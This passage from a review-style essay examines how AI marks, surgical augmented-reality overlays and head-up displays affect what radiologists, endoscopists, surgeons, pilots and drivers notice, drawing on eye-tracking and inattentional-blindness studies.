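| What counted as covered | Area within 2.5° of a fixation | Grid cells within about 1.1° of the path of the gaze |
| Cases behind the coverage result | With and without cancer | 96 films on which the box was correct |
| Reading time | 29.4 s without AI, 30.8 s with it (not significant) | 4.9 s longer with marks |
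| Time until the eyes reached the lesion | 3.4 s without AI, 3.8 s with it (not significant) | 1.3 s shorter with marks |
| Time on the lesion | 4.4 s without AI, 5.4 s with it | 1.3 s longer with marks |
| Coverage | 11.1% without AI, 9.5% with it | 10.5 percentage points higher with marks |

The breast radiologists were more accurate with the AI. The area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random cancer-free one. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, not quite a statistically significant increase. The readers took about as long as before, but they spent more of that time on the lesions and looked at about a seventh less of the breast.

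The AI also assigned each examination to a risk category, which readers could consider before they switched on the marks. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that readers spent less time on low-risk examinations and more on medium-high-risk ones. Gommers suggested in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low scores reassured readers and helped them move on. Some of the lost coverage may therefore come from readers who stopped early on cases the AI rated low-risk, and would have occurred without any marks. But the category is unlikely to be the only cause, because coverage also fell in a case with a very high score. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes two readings that the researchers chose as illustrations. Coverage fell from 12.3% to 9.2% for a healthy woman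 with a low score, and from 8.5% to 6.3% for a woman with cancer and a very high score.

The AI didn't bring readers' eyes to the lesions any sooner, probably because its marks appeared only when readers clicked a button. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers as saying that readers may have begun with their usual search and turned to the marked regions only after clicking. Readers also covered more of the breast before they switched on the marks than afterwards. This is weak evidence that marks narrow a search, since someone who has just searched the breast has less reason to search it again.

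Despite the lower coverage, readers missed fewer cancers with AI, in 115 of 900 readings compared with 165 without it. The split between search, recognition and decision errors didn't change significantly. But an average over all 75 cancers can hide worse performance on those the AI missed. Suppose the AI had missed four cancers, giving the 12 readers 48 chances to catch its errors. If the AI had caused them to miss 12 more of these, the overall figures would still have shown a large improvement. The AI was also unusually good on these cases. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Wolfe noted that it did better alone than the readers did with its help. Because it made so few errors, the study was a weak test of whether readers could catch them.

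The study of chest films has a more basic problem, which is that all three radiologists read the films with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. By the second session they had already practised on all 180 films. Practice alone could have made them faster and led them to look at less of each film, which would make it seem that the boxes had increased time and coverage. The finding that their eyes reached the lesions sooner with boxes is more credible than the rise in coverage, because practice should have made them quicker in the second session, not the first.

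The measurement method may have added to the rise. Matsumoto and colleagues counted every part of the lungs that the gaze path crossed, including parts the eyes passed over during a jump, when people take in very little. A reader who looked back and forth between a box and the rest of the lungs would gain coverage from the jumps themselves. The researchers may still be right that their readers found the marked spot quickly and then checked everything thoroughly. They had told the readers that the software had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, which gave the readers a good reason to keep searching.

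The gaze analysis also left out the 12 films that matter most for oversight, those on which the simulated software missed the lesion and drew no box. One radiologist found only two of these lesions in the first session, with CAD, but eight in the second, without it. The other two did slightly better with CAD, finding eight against seven and seven against five. Together the three found 17 of 36 with CAD and 20 of 36 without it, too small a difference to mean much. The radiologist with the large loss also accepted the software's result on 94.6% of all films, looked at the least of the lungs and read the fastest. Yet on the films included in the gaze analysis, this reader looked at more of the lungs with boxes than without them (a median of 52.9% against 46.8%). If readers search more widely on films with a correct box, we can't infer that they do so on films without one.

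Given these differences, the two studies don't really contradict each other. Both suggest that readers spend longer on a lesion when the software has correctly marked it, and the studies of chest films and colonography show that readers look there sooner when the marks are visible from the start. There is reasonably good evidence that readers search less of a mammogram when they use this type of AI, but nobody has shown that marks generally make radiologists search less of an image. Whether radiologists miss unmarked cancers because they search less is even less certain. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* does report that Taib and colleagues recorded lower fixation rates when the AI missed a cancer, which is consistent with the first of Drew's experiments.

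### Novices and experts

If marks disrupt a habit of searching, they might do more harm to people who are still forming that habit. Belde, Kapaj and colleagues compared six residents with six expert chest radiologists in *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*. Each group read 50 chest films before, during and after using AI that added marks and confidence scores.

The researchers measured how systematic the readers were rather than how much they covered. They divided each film into a seven-by-seven grid and recorded the order in which a reader's eyes visited the cells. They compared these sequences using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of additions, removals and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, and adjusted it for length. For example, a reader might visit cells A, B, C and D on one film and A, C, D and B on the next.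 Removing B and adding it back at the end takes two edits, and dividing by the length of four gives a distance of 0.5. A reader who followed the same route each time would score zero.

The residents' routes became markedly less alike when they used the AI, and stayed less alike after it was removed. The experts' routes didn't change significantly. With only six experts, the study could have missed a modest change, but the difference between the two groups was significant.

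It is harder to say whether this was bad for the residents. In the example, the reader looked at the same four cells both times, so a less systematic search can have the same coverage. Software also puts its marks in different places on different films, so a reader who sensibly checks them first will take a different route each time. But that can't explain why the effect continued when there were no more marks to check. The residents may have lost part of a recently learned routine, although they may also have been tired or bored by the third round. Radiologists learn a fixed search order so that they don't forget a region, and people remember poorly where they have looked. Losing the routine could therefore matter even if coverage on an average film stays the same.

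Other work also suggests that experience protects a reader's search habits. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), a study of bedside chest films, more experienced readers worked faster when AI had filled in a draft report, but they kept their search strategies. Novices gained the most in accuracy and matched the other readers. So a trainee can get better results with an AI while learning less about how to search without one.

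### Colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist looks for polyps in live video while slowly withdrawing a camera from the colon. The endoscopist also steers the camera, so where they look on the screen affects what comes into view as well as what they notice.

In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) had 21 people watch recorded clips instead of steering the camera themselves. Each person saw 29 clips, once with boxes from a commercial detection system and once without. Seventeen clips contained a polyp, and 12 contained only false detections. The software took a median of 1.16 seconds to detect a polyp, but people with boxes took 2.90 seconds to respond, hardly less than the 2.97 seconds they took without them. They may have needed the time to check whether each box was right. With boxes, they also mistook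 normal tissue for a polyp more often, in a median of six clips instead of four.

People's eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had the boxes. The median fell by about 6% over all clips and by 11% in the clips without polyps, where people presumably had to keep searching. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear. Experience gave no obvious protection, since the median fell by about 8% among experienced staff and 3% among novices. Belde and colleagues found a different pattern on chest films. Distance doesn't measure how much of the screen people looked at, though, because eyes that stay near the centre can travel as far as eyes that make one efficient circuit of the screen.

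The shorter distance did not visibly reduce detection. People found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps in both conditions, though the task was so easy that a loss would have been hard to detect. People looked at false boxes for less than half the time the boxes were on screen, and for only a quarter of the time when a box lasted under a second.

There is better evidence that where endoscopists look affects what they find. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review, describes a study of 18 endoscopists in which those who looked more at the outer parts of the view had higher polyp detection rates, though this could just be because better endoscopists look there. A randomised trial called EYE-SIGHT, described in AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, gives stronger evidence. It assigned 400 patients to a normal colonoscopy or one in which an eye tracker gave the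 endoscopist feedback during withdrawal. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 53.3% of patients with the feedback and 39.2% without it. Besides changing where endoscopists looked, the feedback may have made them more careful in general, but the result makes it plausible that a display that narrows their gaze could make them miss polyps.

To test this, researchers would have to record endoscopists' gaze while they use the software on real patients, then count the polyps that both the software and the endoscopist missed. *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* says that a common limitation of existing studies is their reliance on recorded clips, and adds 80 video segments from live procedures. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* lists a completed study from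 Radboud University Medical Center in which endoscopists wore eye-tracking glasses during colonoscopies on 52 patients. Gaze records from such procedures could show whether endoscopists search less of the colon when the software adds marks, but researchers would need to examine the same patients again to find the missed polyps.

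## What surgeons miss under an augmented view

A surgeon operating through an endoscope usually steers the camera to reach a particular structure and work on it, not to search everywhere for disease. Augmented reality helps by drawing hidden anatomy over the live image. The surgeon still has to notice anything important that the software doesn't draw, such as a bleeding vessel or a piece of equipment left in the patient.

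### What the software draws

During sinus surgery, some of the arteries and nerves that the surgeon must avoid lie behind bone. In *Three-dimensional virtual navigation versus conventional image guidance*, Dixon, Chan and colleagues describe software that can show them anyway. Someone outlines the structures on a CT scan. Markers on the head and the endoscope let a tracking system determine where the endoscope is pointing, and the software draws the outlines from the same viewpoint. Their system showed the drawing on a monitor next to the endoscope image, whereas an augmented view puts it on top of the image. *Augmented Reality in Extratemporal Lobe Epilepsy Surgery* describes an operating microscope that adds outlines of lesions, blood vessels and other structures at risk to the brain surgeon's view.

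A solid shape drawn over the surgeon's view can hide whatever is underneath it. A thin outline hides less, but its edges can make a small object nearby harder to pick out. The surgeon may also concentrate on the drawing and neglect everything else, even if the drawing is on a different screen.

The overlay can also be in the wrong place. In *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026), participants used an overlay to find places where a surgeon might have left some of a tumour behind. They reported that it seemed off by 1–2 millimetres sideways and up to a centimetre in depth.

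### A screw and a displaced nerve

Benjamin Dixon and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem in 2013. As Hults and colleagues describe it, 32 surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model. Fifteen saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves, and 17 had an ordinary view. Nobody had told either group about a stray screw in the cadaver or an optic nerve hanging into the sinus.

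The group with the overlay navigated more accurately, but only one of the 15 noticed either the screw or the nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 without the overlay.

The experimenters asked four questions, starting with "Did you notice anything unusual?" and ending with specific ones such as "Did you notice a screw?" Only four of the 32 reported anything unusual in response to the general question, so most of the 13 who noticed something must have said so only after more specific ones. This fits Nartker and colleagues' finding that people are reluctant to say yes to a vague question. Some people may also have said yes to a specific question without having seen the object. But both groups answered the same questions, so neither reluctance nor false reports easily explain such a large gap between them.

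Having two unexpected objects is a more serious complication, because finding one could have prompted people to look for the other, but the counts show no sign of this. Without the overlay, seven people noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve. Twelve noticed at least one, so only two noticed both, and we would expect about three if noticing one were independent of noticing the other.

Each person had two chances to notice something, so it is fairer to compare the groups on one object at a time. The overlay's effect looks smaller this way but doesn't disappear. Seven of the 17 people without the overlay noticed the screw, compared with one of the 15 with it. For the nerve, it was seven of 17 compared with none of 15. Chance alone would produce gaps at least this large about 4% of the time for the screw and 1% for the nerve.

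The screw is a cleaner test than the displaced nerve because the overlay outlined the optic nerves, and an outline may have covered the displaced nerve or made it seem accounted for.

### Three later experiments

In 2014 Dixon's group repeated the task with 50 ear, nose and throat surgeons and residents. This time everyone had guidance, which half saw over the endoscope image and half saw on a second monitor.

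Marcus, Pratt and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative effectiveness and safety of image guidance systems in surgery*, asked 50 novice surgeons, in five groups of ten, to find an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) in a model head. One group had no guidance, and one had the usual three cross-sections of the brain on a separate screen. The other three each had a different overlay: a solid shape, a wire mesh, or a partly transparent view that appeared on demand. The only unexpected object was a surgical clip.

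Archie Hughes-Hallett and colleagues (2015) had 73 surgeons and residents watch a video of an operation in which a swab was visible near the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. The video had a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or none. About half the participants also had to count the movements of two instruments.

The table shows how many people noticed each object.

| Experiment | Object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Overlay |
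| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dixon, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | not tested | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, 2013 | Displaced nerve | 7 of 17 | not tested | 0 of 15 |
| Dixon, 2014 | Screw | not tested | 15 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Dixon, 2014 | Displaced nerve | not tested | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Marcus and colleagues | Clip | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 30 |
| Hughes-Hallett, 2015 | Swab | 7 of 24 | not tested | 12 of 49 |
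| Hughes-Hallett, 2015 | Suture | 22 of 24 | not tested | 44 of 49 |

### Whether the drawing itself is to blame

In the experiment by Marcus and colleagues, moving the guidance to a separate screen didn't solve the problem, which suggests that surgeons don't miss things mainly because lines and shapes cover the tissue. Four of the ten people with a separate screen noticed the clip, the same as with the wire mesh and with the on-demand view. Two of ten noticed it with the solid overlay. The researchers concluded that the solid overlay caused the most inattentional blindness, but the difference is only two people. Nine of ten people noticed the clip without guidance, compared with 14 of 40 with some form of it, and that difference is much harder to attribute to chance.

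In Dixon's second experiment, fewer people noticed the screw with the overlay than with the second monitor, which suggests that the overlay deserves a larger share of the blame. Chance would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time. Hardly anyone in either group noticed the nerve, although Hults and colleagues suggest that it may have been less conspicuous than in the first experiment.

A separate screen also has a drawback, because surgeons have to look away from the patient to use it. *Visual marker-based augmented reality for intraoperative ultrasound in minimally invasive surgery* reports that surgeons shifted their gaze between monitors an average of 8.4 times per target when the ultrasound image was on its own screen, and 1.8 times when the software overlaid it on the main view. So although the separate-screen and overlay groups noticed the clip at similar rates, they may have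 missed it for different reasons. The separate-screen group may have been looking elsewhere, while the overlay group may have been looking at the outlines.

Putting guidance in front of people's eyes can help them notice things they know to watch for. *A Wearable Navigation Display can Improve Attentiveness to the Surgical Field* (2016) describes an experiment in which 12 people without surgical experience positioned a tool on a plastic thigh bone and pressed a button whenever lights on the bone came on. They took an average of 2.24 seconds to respond when the guidance was on a small display in front of one eye, and 3.78 seconds when it was on a monitor 1.5 metres away. But the lights came on repeatedly and responding to them was part of the task, whereas surgeons aren't asked to signal when they see a stray screw.

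Studies of anaesthesia also have mixed results. *Current Clinical and Educational Uses of Immersive Reality in Anesthesia* describes one simulation in which a head-mounted display didn't interfere with 12 anaesthesiologists' ability to detect clinical events, and may have helped them detect some sooner while they were busy with a procedure. Other researchers reported that such displays might make people less likely to detect unexpected events.

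Where guidance appears can affect patient safety even when nothing unexpected happens. In *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance*, 36 experienced surgeons removed gallbladders in a simulator, where the overlay could line up with the anatomy perfectly, which isn't possible in a real patient. Surgeons with the overlay caused fewer perforations and serious complications than those with no guidance, but surgeons with the guidance beside the image caused fewer still and found it less distracting. Misalignment can't have caused the overlay's disadvantage. The trial also shows that overlays can make an operation safer overall, which a hospital would have to weigh against a greater risk of missing something unexpected.

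### Workload

Hughes-Hallett and colleagues suspected that the misses in Dixon's experiments came from the extra work of using the guidance system, because participants had to keep a tracked probe and a reference marker in a camera's view. When participants watched a video instead, they didn't have to do this, and the overlay's effect largely disappeared. About 24% noticed the swab with an overlay and 29% without.

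The counting task made a much larger difference. Only three of the 39 people who were counting instrument movements noticed the swab (8%), compared with 16 of the 34 who just watched (47%). But about 90% of each group noticed the suture.

The suture was in the middle of the picture and the swab near the edge, and people who were counting may have looked less at the edges. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (2026) reports that in 26 gallbladder operations, surgeons' average gaze position was almost exactly the centre of the monitor. That is suggestive, but the average would also be at the centre if surgeons often looked at opposite edges. The swab and the suture also differ in more than position.

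The experiment does not prove that overlays are harmless. Given the number of participants, the true effect of an overlay on noticing the swab could plausibly be anything from a drop of 27 percentage points to a rise of 17. That range excludes a drop as large as the one Dixon found for the screw, but not a smaller one that would still be serious. Almost nobody who was counting noticed the swab anyway, so an overlay could hardly have made them do worse. Participants also only had to watch a video or count movements in it, so they could ignore an outline that a surgeon would be following.

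Workload also doesn't easily explain the result of Dixon's first experiment, because surgeons tend to find guided tasks easier. Dixon and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which trainees reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with three-dimensional guidance than without it. But a surgeon who feels less burdened may still have no attention to spare, because lining up a probe with an outline can absorb them completely.

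### A narrower task

Guidance may also change what a surgeon needs to look at. Without it, surgeons have to examine the tissue to work out where they are, and may come across a screw or a displaced nerve as they do. With an outline to follow, they can reach the target while examining much less of the tissue.

This explanation fits most of the results. It accounts for the same people navigating better but noticing less, and for the losses with a separate screen. It also explains why Hughes-Hallett's overlays had so little effect, since they didn't help anyone with the assigned task.

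However, Marcus and colleagues found that guided surgeons finished sooner and moved the tool a shorter distance, so the clip may have been in view for less time or from fewer angles. Extra time on screen made little difference in Wood and Simons's experiments, but the unexpected object there was in plain view. A surgeon who takes a longer route through a cavity may uncover things that were out of sight. Researchers could test this by recording when the clip was visible to each surgeon and comparing only those who had a similar chance to see it.

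A thesis from Flinders University, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, suggests that the narrower task is only part of the explanation. People searched for threatening characters, with or without marks that pointed some of them out. More people missed a single rare threat when they had marks, even uninformative ones. An uninformative mark offers no shortcut, so it probably did harm by attracting attention. The pattern of attention differed between informative and uninformative marks, which suggests that both mechanisms can operate.

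The radiologists who missed the gorilla in the lung scans had no overlay or guidance. A demanding search for something specific was enough to make them miss it. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published that experiment in 2013. Hults and colleagues note that the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average lung nodule, and that all 25 people without medical training missed it too.

Only four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla, while nine of the ten novice surgeons without guidance noticed the clip. Because unaided people's results vary this much, we can judge an overlay only by comparing how many people miss something with it and without it on the same task. The gorilla result also shows that keeping surgeons' eyes on the operation isn't enough, since they could look straight at a problem and still miss it.

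### Headsets and anatomy drawn by AI

Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Will You Be Aware?*, tested a headset that guides people through chest compressions on a mannequin. A circle above the wrist changed size and colour to show compression depth, and a gauge showed the rate. During the task, the mannequin might vomit or start to bleed from the abdomen, or a virtual ambulance might arrive. The researchers analysed 30 participants, using observation and questionnaires to measure how aware they were of these events.

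People who were less aware had spent more of their time looking at the virtual content. Everyone compared was wearing the headset, so this doesn't establish that the display made them miss things. Someone who struggled with the compressions would have had good reason to watch the circle and less attention left for the patient. All but one of the 36 people originally recruited considered the depth display helpful, so we can't learn much about this risk from users' approval.

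In *Mixed Reality Guidance of a Surgical Scalpel Using Magic Leap* (2025), surgeons cut a 3D-printed liver more precisely with a headset, and some briefly switched off the overlay to check what was underneath. Being able to switch the overlay on and off helps surgeons who think to do it, but six of the ten people with the on-demand overlay in the 2015 experiment still missed the clip.

In newer systems, the software also determines what the overlay shows. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes GoNoGoNet, a model that marks safe and dangerous areas in colour on the surgeon's view during gallbladder surgery. Its developers trained it on areas that experts had marked. With this type of overlay, nobody has time to check each drawing before the surgeon sees it, as they could with a CT scan outlined beforehand. If the model colours a dangerous area as safe, the surgeon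 has to catch the error while operating.

*FASL-Seg* (2025), which presents a model for outlining anatomy and instruments, warns that surgeons may come to trust accurate overlays too much, and that a faulty outline could lead them to miss a bleeding point. The researchers plan to make uncertain areas look different and to let surgeons dismiss the overlay with a foot switch. Showing uncertainty could help when the model is unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong or was never trained to outline the problem.

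Precision and ease of use are easier to measure than what surgeons overlook. *Augmented Reality in Navigated Surgery* (Nicolai, Tabernée Heijtmeijer et al., 2026) reviews systems that surgeons had tested on patients, focusing on accuracy, usability and what affects adoption. Experimenters could use a simulator to study oversights safely, comparing surgeons who have the overlay with surgeons who don't. They could colour one dangerous area as safe to see whether surgeons catch the software's errors, and leave a swab near the edge of the view to see whether they still notice things unrelated to the software.

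## What drivers and pilots miss with head-up displays

A head-up display (HUD) projects information into a pilot's or driver's forward view, so they can read it without looking down at the instruments. Newer versions use augmented reality to draw boxes, arrows and outlines that appear to sit on objects outside. Surgeons with an augmented view also see drawings over the scene, but on a road or runway the scene changes quickly. A driver may have two seconds to notice a brake light and cannot go back to it later, as a radiologist can with a corner of an X-ray.

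The graphics can affect what people notice in four ways. A mark can help a driver notice the hazard it points to. It can also make the driver notice an unmarked hazard later or miss it. The graphics can cover an object or clutter the view around it. And a display can hold a driver's attention because it has something to read or follow, even if it marks nothing.

### The aircraft on the runway

In 1980 Fischer, Haines and Price reported a NASA experiment in which another aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway during a simulated landing. Pilots took longer to respond with a HUD than with instruments lower in the cockpit, and two of the eight pilots never detected the aircraft (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025, *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS*). The two displays had different formats, so Wickens and Long later repeated the test with identical symbols in both positions.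 Pilots were again slower with the HUD.

*Attentional Limitations with Head-Up Displays* (McCann, Foyle and Johnston, 1993) tested the possible explanation that people can attend to either the display or the world behind it, but not both at once. If so, pilots using a HUD still have to switch their attention, even though they don't have to move their eyes. Symbols that move with the outside world, such as an outline fixed to the runway, seem to reduce the problem, perhaps because pilots can treat the outline and the runway as one object.

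*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened. Pilots missed 36% of the events outside the window when they had a HUD and 27% when they didn't. But for the first failure in an experiment, which was the most surprising, they missed 37% with a HUD and 48% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For later failures, they missed 40% with a HUD and 28% without. The first-failure result conflicts with an earlier meta-analysis, which found that HUDs made pilots worse at detecting very rare events.

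The pooled comparison is rough, though, because it combines events from studies that differed in more than the HUD. Several studies without a HUD used another display that kept pilots looking down. The experiment that moved identical symbols from one position to another is better evidence about the HUD itself.

The other display was a "highway in the sky", which shows the planned route as a three-dimensional tunnel for the pilot to fly through. *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009), a conference paper from the same project, reports that pilots missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window with this display and 26% without it. Wickens and Alexander (2009) raised the same concern about compelling 3D displays in the cockpit. *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists such displays among the causes of attentional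 tunnelling, in which one source of information absorbs a person's attention at the expense of others.

Much of the loss with the highway display may come from where pilots look. Wickens and colleagues built a computer model in which a simulated eye moves around the cockpit about twice a second. The eye goes most often to places where information changes frequently or matters for an important task, and less often to places that take effort to reach. The model counts an unexpected event as missed if the eye hasn't reached it within 7.5 seconds, so every miss in the model is a failure to look. Its predictions still came within 14 percentage points of the real miss rates in all six conditions the researchers tested, with a correlation of 0.73.

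The test covered only six rates and did not include the comparison with and without a HUD. Failure to look would also be a poor explanation for misses with a HUD, because the pilot is already facing the runway.

### Cues that save a search

Military researchers have studied displays that point people to a specific target. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them from the military, searched virtual hilly terrain for targets such as tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed the way and turned into a sight when the target came into view. The terrain sometimes also contained a nuclear device, and participants were told that reporting it took priority over everything else.

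The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the nuclear device. People found the device more often when the symbols were attached to the terrain than when they stayed in a fixed place on the display. The participants had heard about the device, so this tested how well they divided their attention, which most oversight also requires.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model of search that helps to explain the effect. Suppose a person inspects n objects one at a time, takes time T over each, and needs a fixed time a to confirm the target and respond. On average the target turns up halfway through, so the search takes

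a + nT/2.

With a perfect cue, the person inspects only one object, and the search takes a + T. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, a cue cut the average search time from 10 seconds to 5. The researchers estimated a at 4.6 seconds and T at 0.33 seconds, so the cue spared people from inspecting about 15 objects. It saves time because people skip most of the scene, which also gives them fewer chances to notice anything else.

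Warden and colleagues then tested what happens when the cue is wrong. Fifty-six students wearing a headset searched a room for one of 48 objects built from coloured blocks, after studying a picture of it for five seconds. Depending on the trial, an arrow pointed to the object, a small map showed its position, an icon kept its picture in view, or there was no cue. For half the students, the cue was wrong 17% of the time. On those trials, the target was missing and the cue indicated a look-alike. The students had been warned that the cues could be wrong, and they could report that the target was absent.

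Without a cue, students were right about 65% of the time. With the arrow, they were right 89% of the time when it was correct and 13% when it was wrong. With the icon, the figures were 80% and 43%. Students did about the same with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each type, but the gap between arrow and icon is too large to be explained by chance. The icon didn't show where to look and made students slower than they were with no cue. They had to compare the blocks themselves, with the picture in front of them, so they caught more of the errors.

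Students took longer on average when the cue was wrong. Some may have doubted the cue and followed it anyway, unlike the students in the spacecraft simulation who followed a wrong diagnosis at their usual pace. But the average presumably also includes students who caught the error and needed extra time to search the room for a target that wasn't there.

Following a wrong arrow is a commission error, so these figures don't measure how often people miss unmarked targets. Warden and colleagues also describe an experiment in which soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time. Showing the cue as an arrow in a headset, rather than on a handheld display, helped the soldiers more when the cue was right and misled them more when it was wrong. Headset cues also made people less likely to detect other important threats that had no cue.

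### Marked and unmarked pedestrians

Marks can help drivers too. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite earlier research in which visual cues to a road hazard's location helped drivers find it faster. *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards* describes an experiment by Muela and colleagues, who stopped road videos abruptly and asked viewers what would happen next. Viewers were more accurate after a cue to the developing hazard than after a cue to somewhere else. Correct cues could have helped, wrong cues could have hurt, or both.

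In *Inattentional Blindness in Augmented Reality Head-Up Display-Assisted Driving*, Wang, Wu and Chen (2022) assigned 60 people to three groups, each of which watched a different type of driving video with added graphics. The viewers had to respond to any critical event, but the researchers recorded only their responses to pedestrians crossing the road. Viewers missed fewer pedestrians when the display marked them and more when it didn't, as in Drew's first experiment with simulated CAD.

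In a second experiment, 20 people watched videos in which the display never marked the pedestrians, and they missed more pedestrians under high workload than under low. Wang and colleagues conclude that workload intensifies the effect of the display. But every video had the graphics, so the result shows only that busy people miss more pedestrians. High workload might have increased misses just as much without a display, as counting instrument movements did in the surgical experiment.

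An unmarked hazard may also pass behind an unrelated graphic. In *Inattentional blindness to unexpected hazard in augmented reality head-up display assisted driving*, Chen, Song and Wang (2023) showed 30 people videos in which a pedestrian or motorcycle appeared unexpectedly and the display failed to mark it. The hazard briefly overlapped a graphic in some videos and stayed outside it in others. When the graphic was at the side of the view, people missed more of the hazards that overlapped it than of those that stayed outside, and the reverse was true when the graphic was in the centre.

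This suggests two different problems. Lines at the side of the view, where people see little detail, may easily hide or break up the shape of a pedestrian. A driver looking straight at a graphic in the centre may see what is behind it well enough but have little attention left for the surroundings. Chen and colleagues measured missed hazards and response times, which can't confirm either explanation. Still, if the pattern holds, moving graphics out of the driver's central view would replace one problem with another.

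The shape of a mark can also affect how quickly drivers respond. *Directing driver attention with augmented reality cues* (Rusch, Schall and colleagues, 2013) mentions a pilot study in which a solid, unchanging diamond over a hazard slowed drivers' responses because it hid the details they needed to identify the hazard. A diamond of broken lines that gradually closed around the hazard didn't seem to have this effect.

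A head-up display that people find less demanding won't necessarily help them notice more. In *Spatial Plane Positioning of AR-HUD Graphics* (2025), 45 people watched driving videos in which the navigation graphics lay flat along the road, stood upright, or combined the two. They found the flat graphics less demanding than the upright ones, but missed red lights, braking cars and pedestrians about equally often in all three versions. The experiment didn't include videos without the graphics, so it can't show whether the graphics caused any of these misses.

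### A rural road where marks did no harm

The main contrary study, by Rusch and colleagues, used the diamond of broken lines. Twenty-seven drivers, with an average age of 45, drove 54 miles of straight rural road in a simulator. They followed another car and flashed their headlights when they could identify a pedestrian, vehicle or warning sign at the roadside. On half of the drives, the display marked these targets as the driver came within 350 metres. It never marked the other objects, such as a phone booth or a dumpster, that sometimes stood on the opposite side of the road. After passing, drivers answered a question about what had been there.

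The drivers correctly answered an average of 17.26 of the 18 questions on each drive. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the marks ran from 0.08 fewer correct answers to 0.47 more, so the marks almost certainly didn't cause a large overall loss on this task. Rusch and colleagues also report finding the same pattern in a later study of older drivers.

The task was unlikely to reveal a drawback of the marks, however. Drivers were already getting 96% of the answers right. The score also combined questions about marked targets with questions about unmarked objects, so better memory for the targets could have hidden worse memory for the rest. And each drive with marks came after one without, so drivers had more practice by the time they saw the marks.

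Drivers also had plenty of time and good reason to look at both sides of the road. The simulator hid the target as soon as they flashed their headlights, which left them free to look elsewhere. The regular questions also reminded them that the unmarked objects mattered. *The Commingled Division of Visual Attention* raises a similar concern about its own experiment. Participants had to report on every trial whether a shape had appeared, which probably made them more alert to it than drivers normally are to a sudden threat.

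The system's mistakes did no measurable harm either. Of the three marked drives, one had only correct marks, one had 15% false marks, and one left 15% of the targets unmarked. Drivers did equally well on all three. But false marks appeared only when there was nothing else at the roadside, so they couldn't distract drivers from a real object. On the drive with missing marks, only about three of the 18 targets were unmarked, and the researchers compared whole drives, not the drivers' responses to those three. If drivers had become 20 percentage points less likely to notice an unmarked target, they would have missed only about 0.6 more targets per drive.

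The evidence for a benefit has a similar weakness. Drivers noticed more pedestrians and warning signs after the first drive, which had no marks, and they kept doing so on later drives without marks. The marks may have taught drivers what to look for, or the drivers may just have got used to the simulator.

The study is good evidence that a light, well-drawn mark needn't distract experienced drivers on a quiet road. It is much weaker evidence about busy streets, where drivers face several hazards at once and don't have time to look at each in turn.

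### Text messages on a real road

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite an analysis of British accident data in which "looked but failed to see" was the third most common type of accident. They used a real car on a closed test road to find out whether such failures happen more often when drivers read from a HUD.

Twenty-four drivers followed another car at 35 miles per hour, about 150 metres behind it. On most stretches they also read text messages of one, two or three lines aloud from the head-up display. They had to call out when the car in front switched on a brake light for two seconds, or when they saw a child-sized mannequin or a small wooden target at the roadside. Each driver had 24 of these events, six of them with no message to read.

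| Messages on the display | Events | Missed | Noticed late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 144 | 4 | 1 |
| One line | 144 | 9 | 5 |
| Two lines | 144 | 14 | 5 |
| Three lines | 144 | 15 | 7 |

Drivers missed or responded late to 3% of events when no message was displayed and 10–15% when one was. The differences between one-, two- and three-line messages weren't statistically significant, so we don't know whether splitting a long message into shorter ones would help. Drivers also called out events later, at an average distance of 114 feet with three-line messages compared with 151 feet with no message, a delay of about 0.7 seconds at that speed. The researchers could calculate distances for only about half of the events.

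The drivers stayed in their lanes throughout, so an observer could not have told from their steering that they were missing things. Similarly, the surgeons who navigated best with an overlay were the ones who overlooked the screw.

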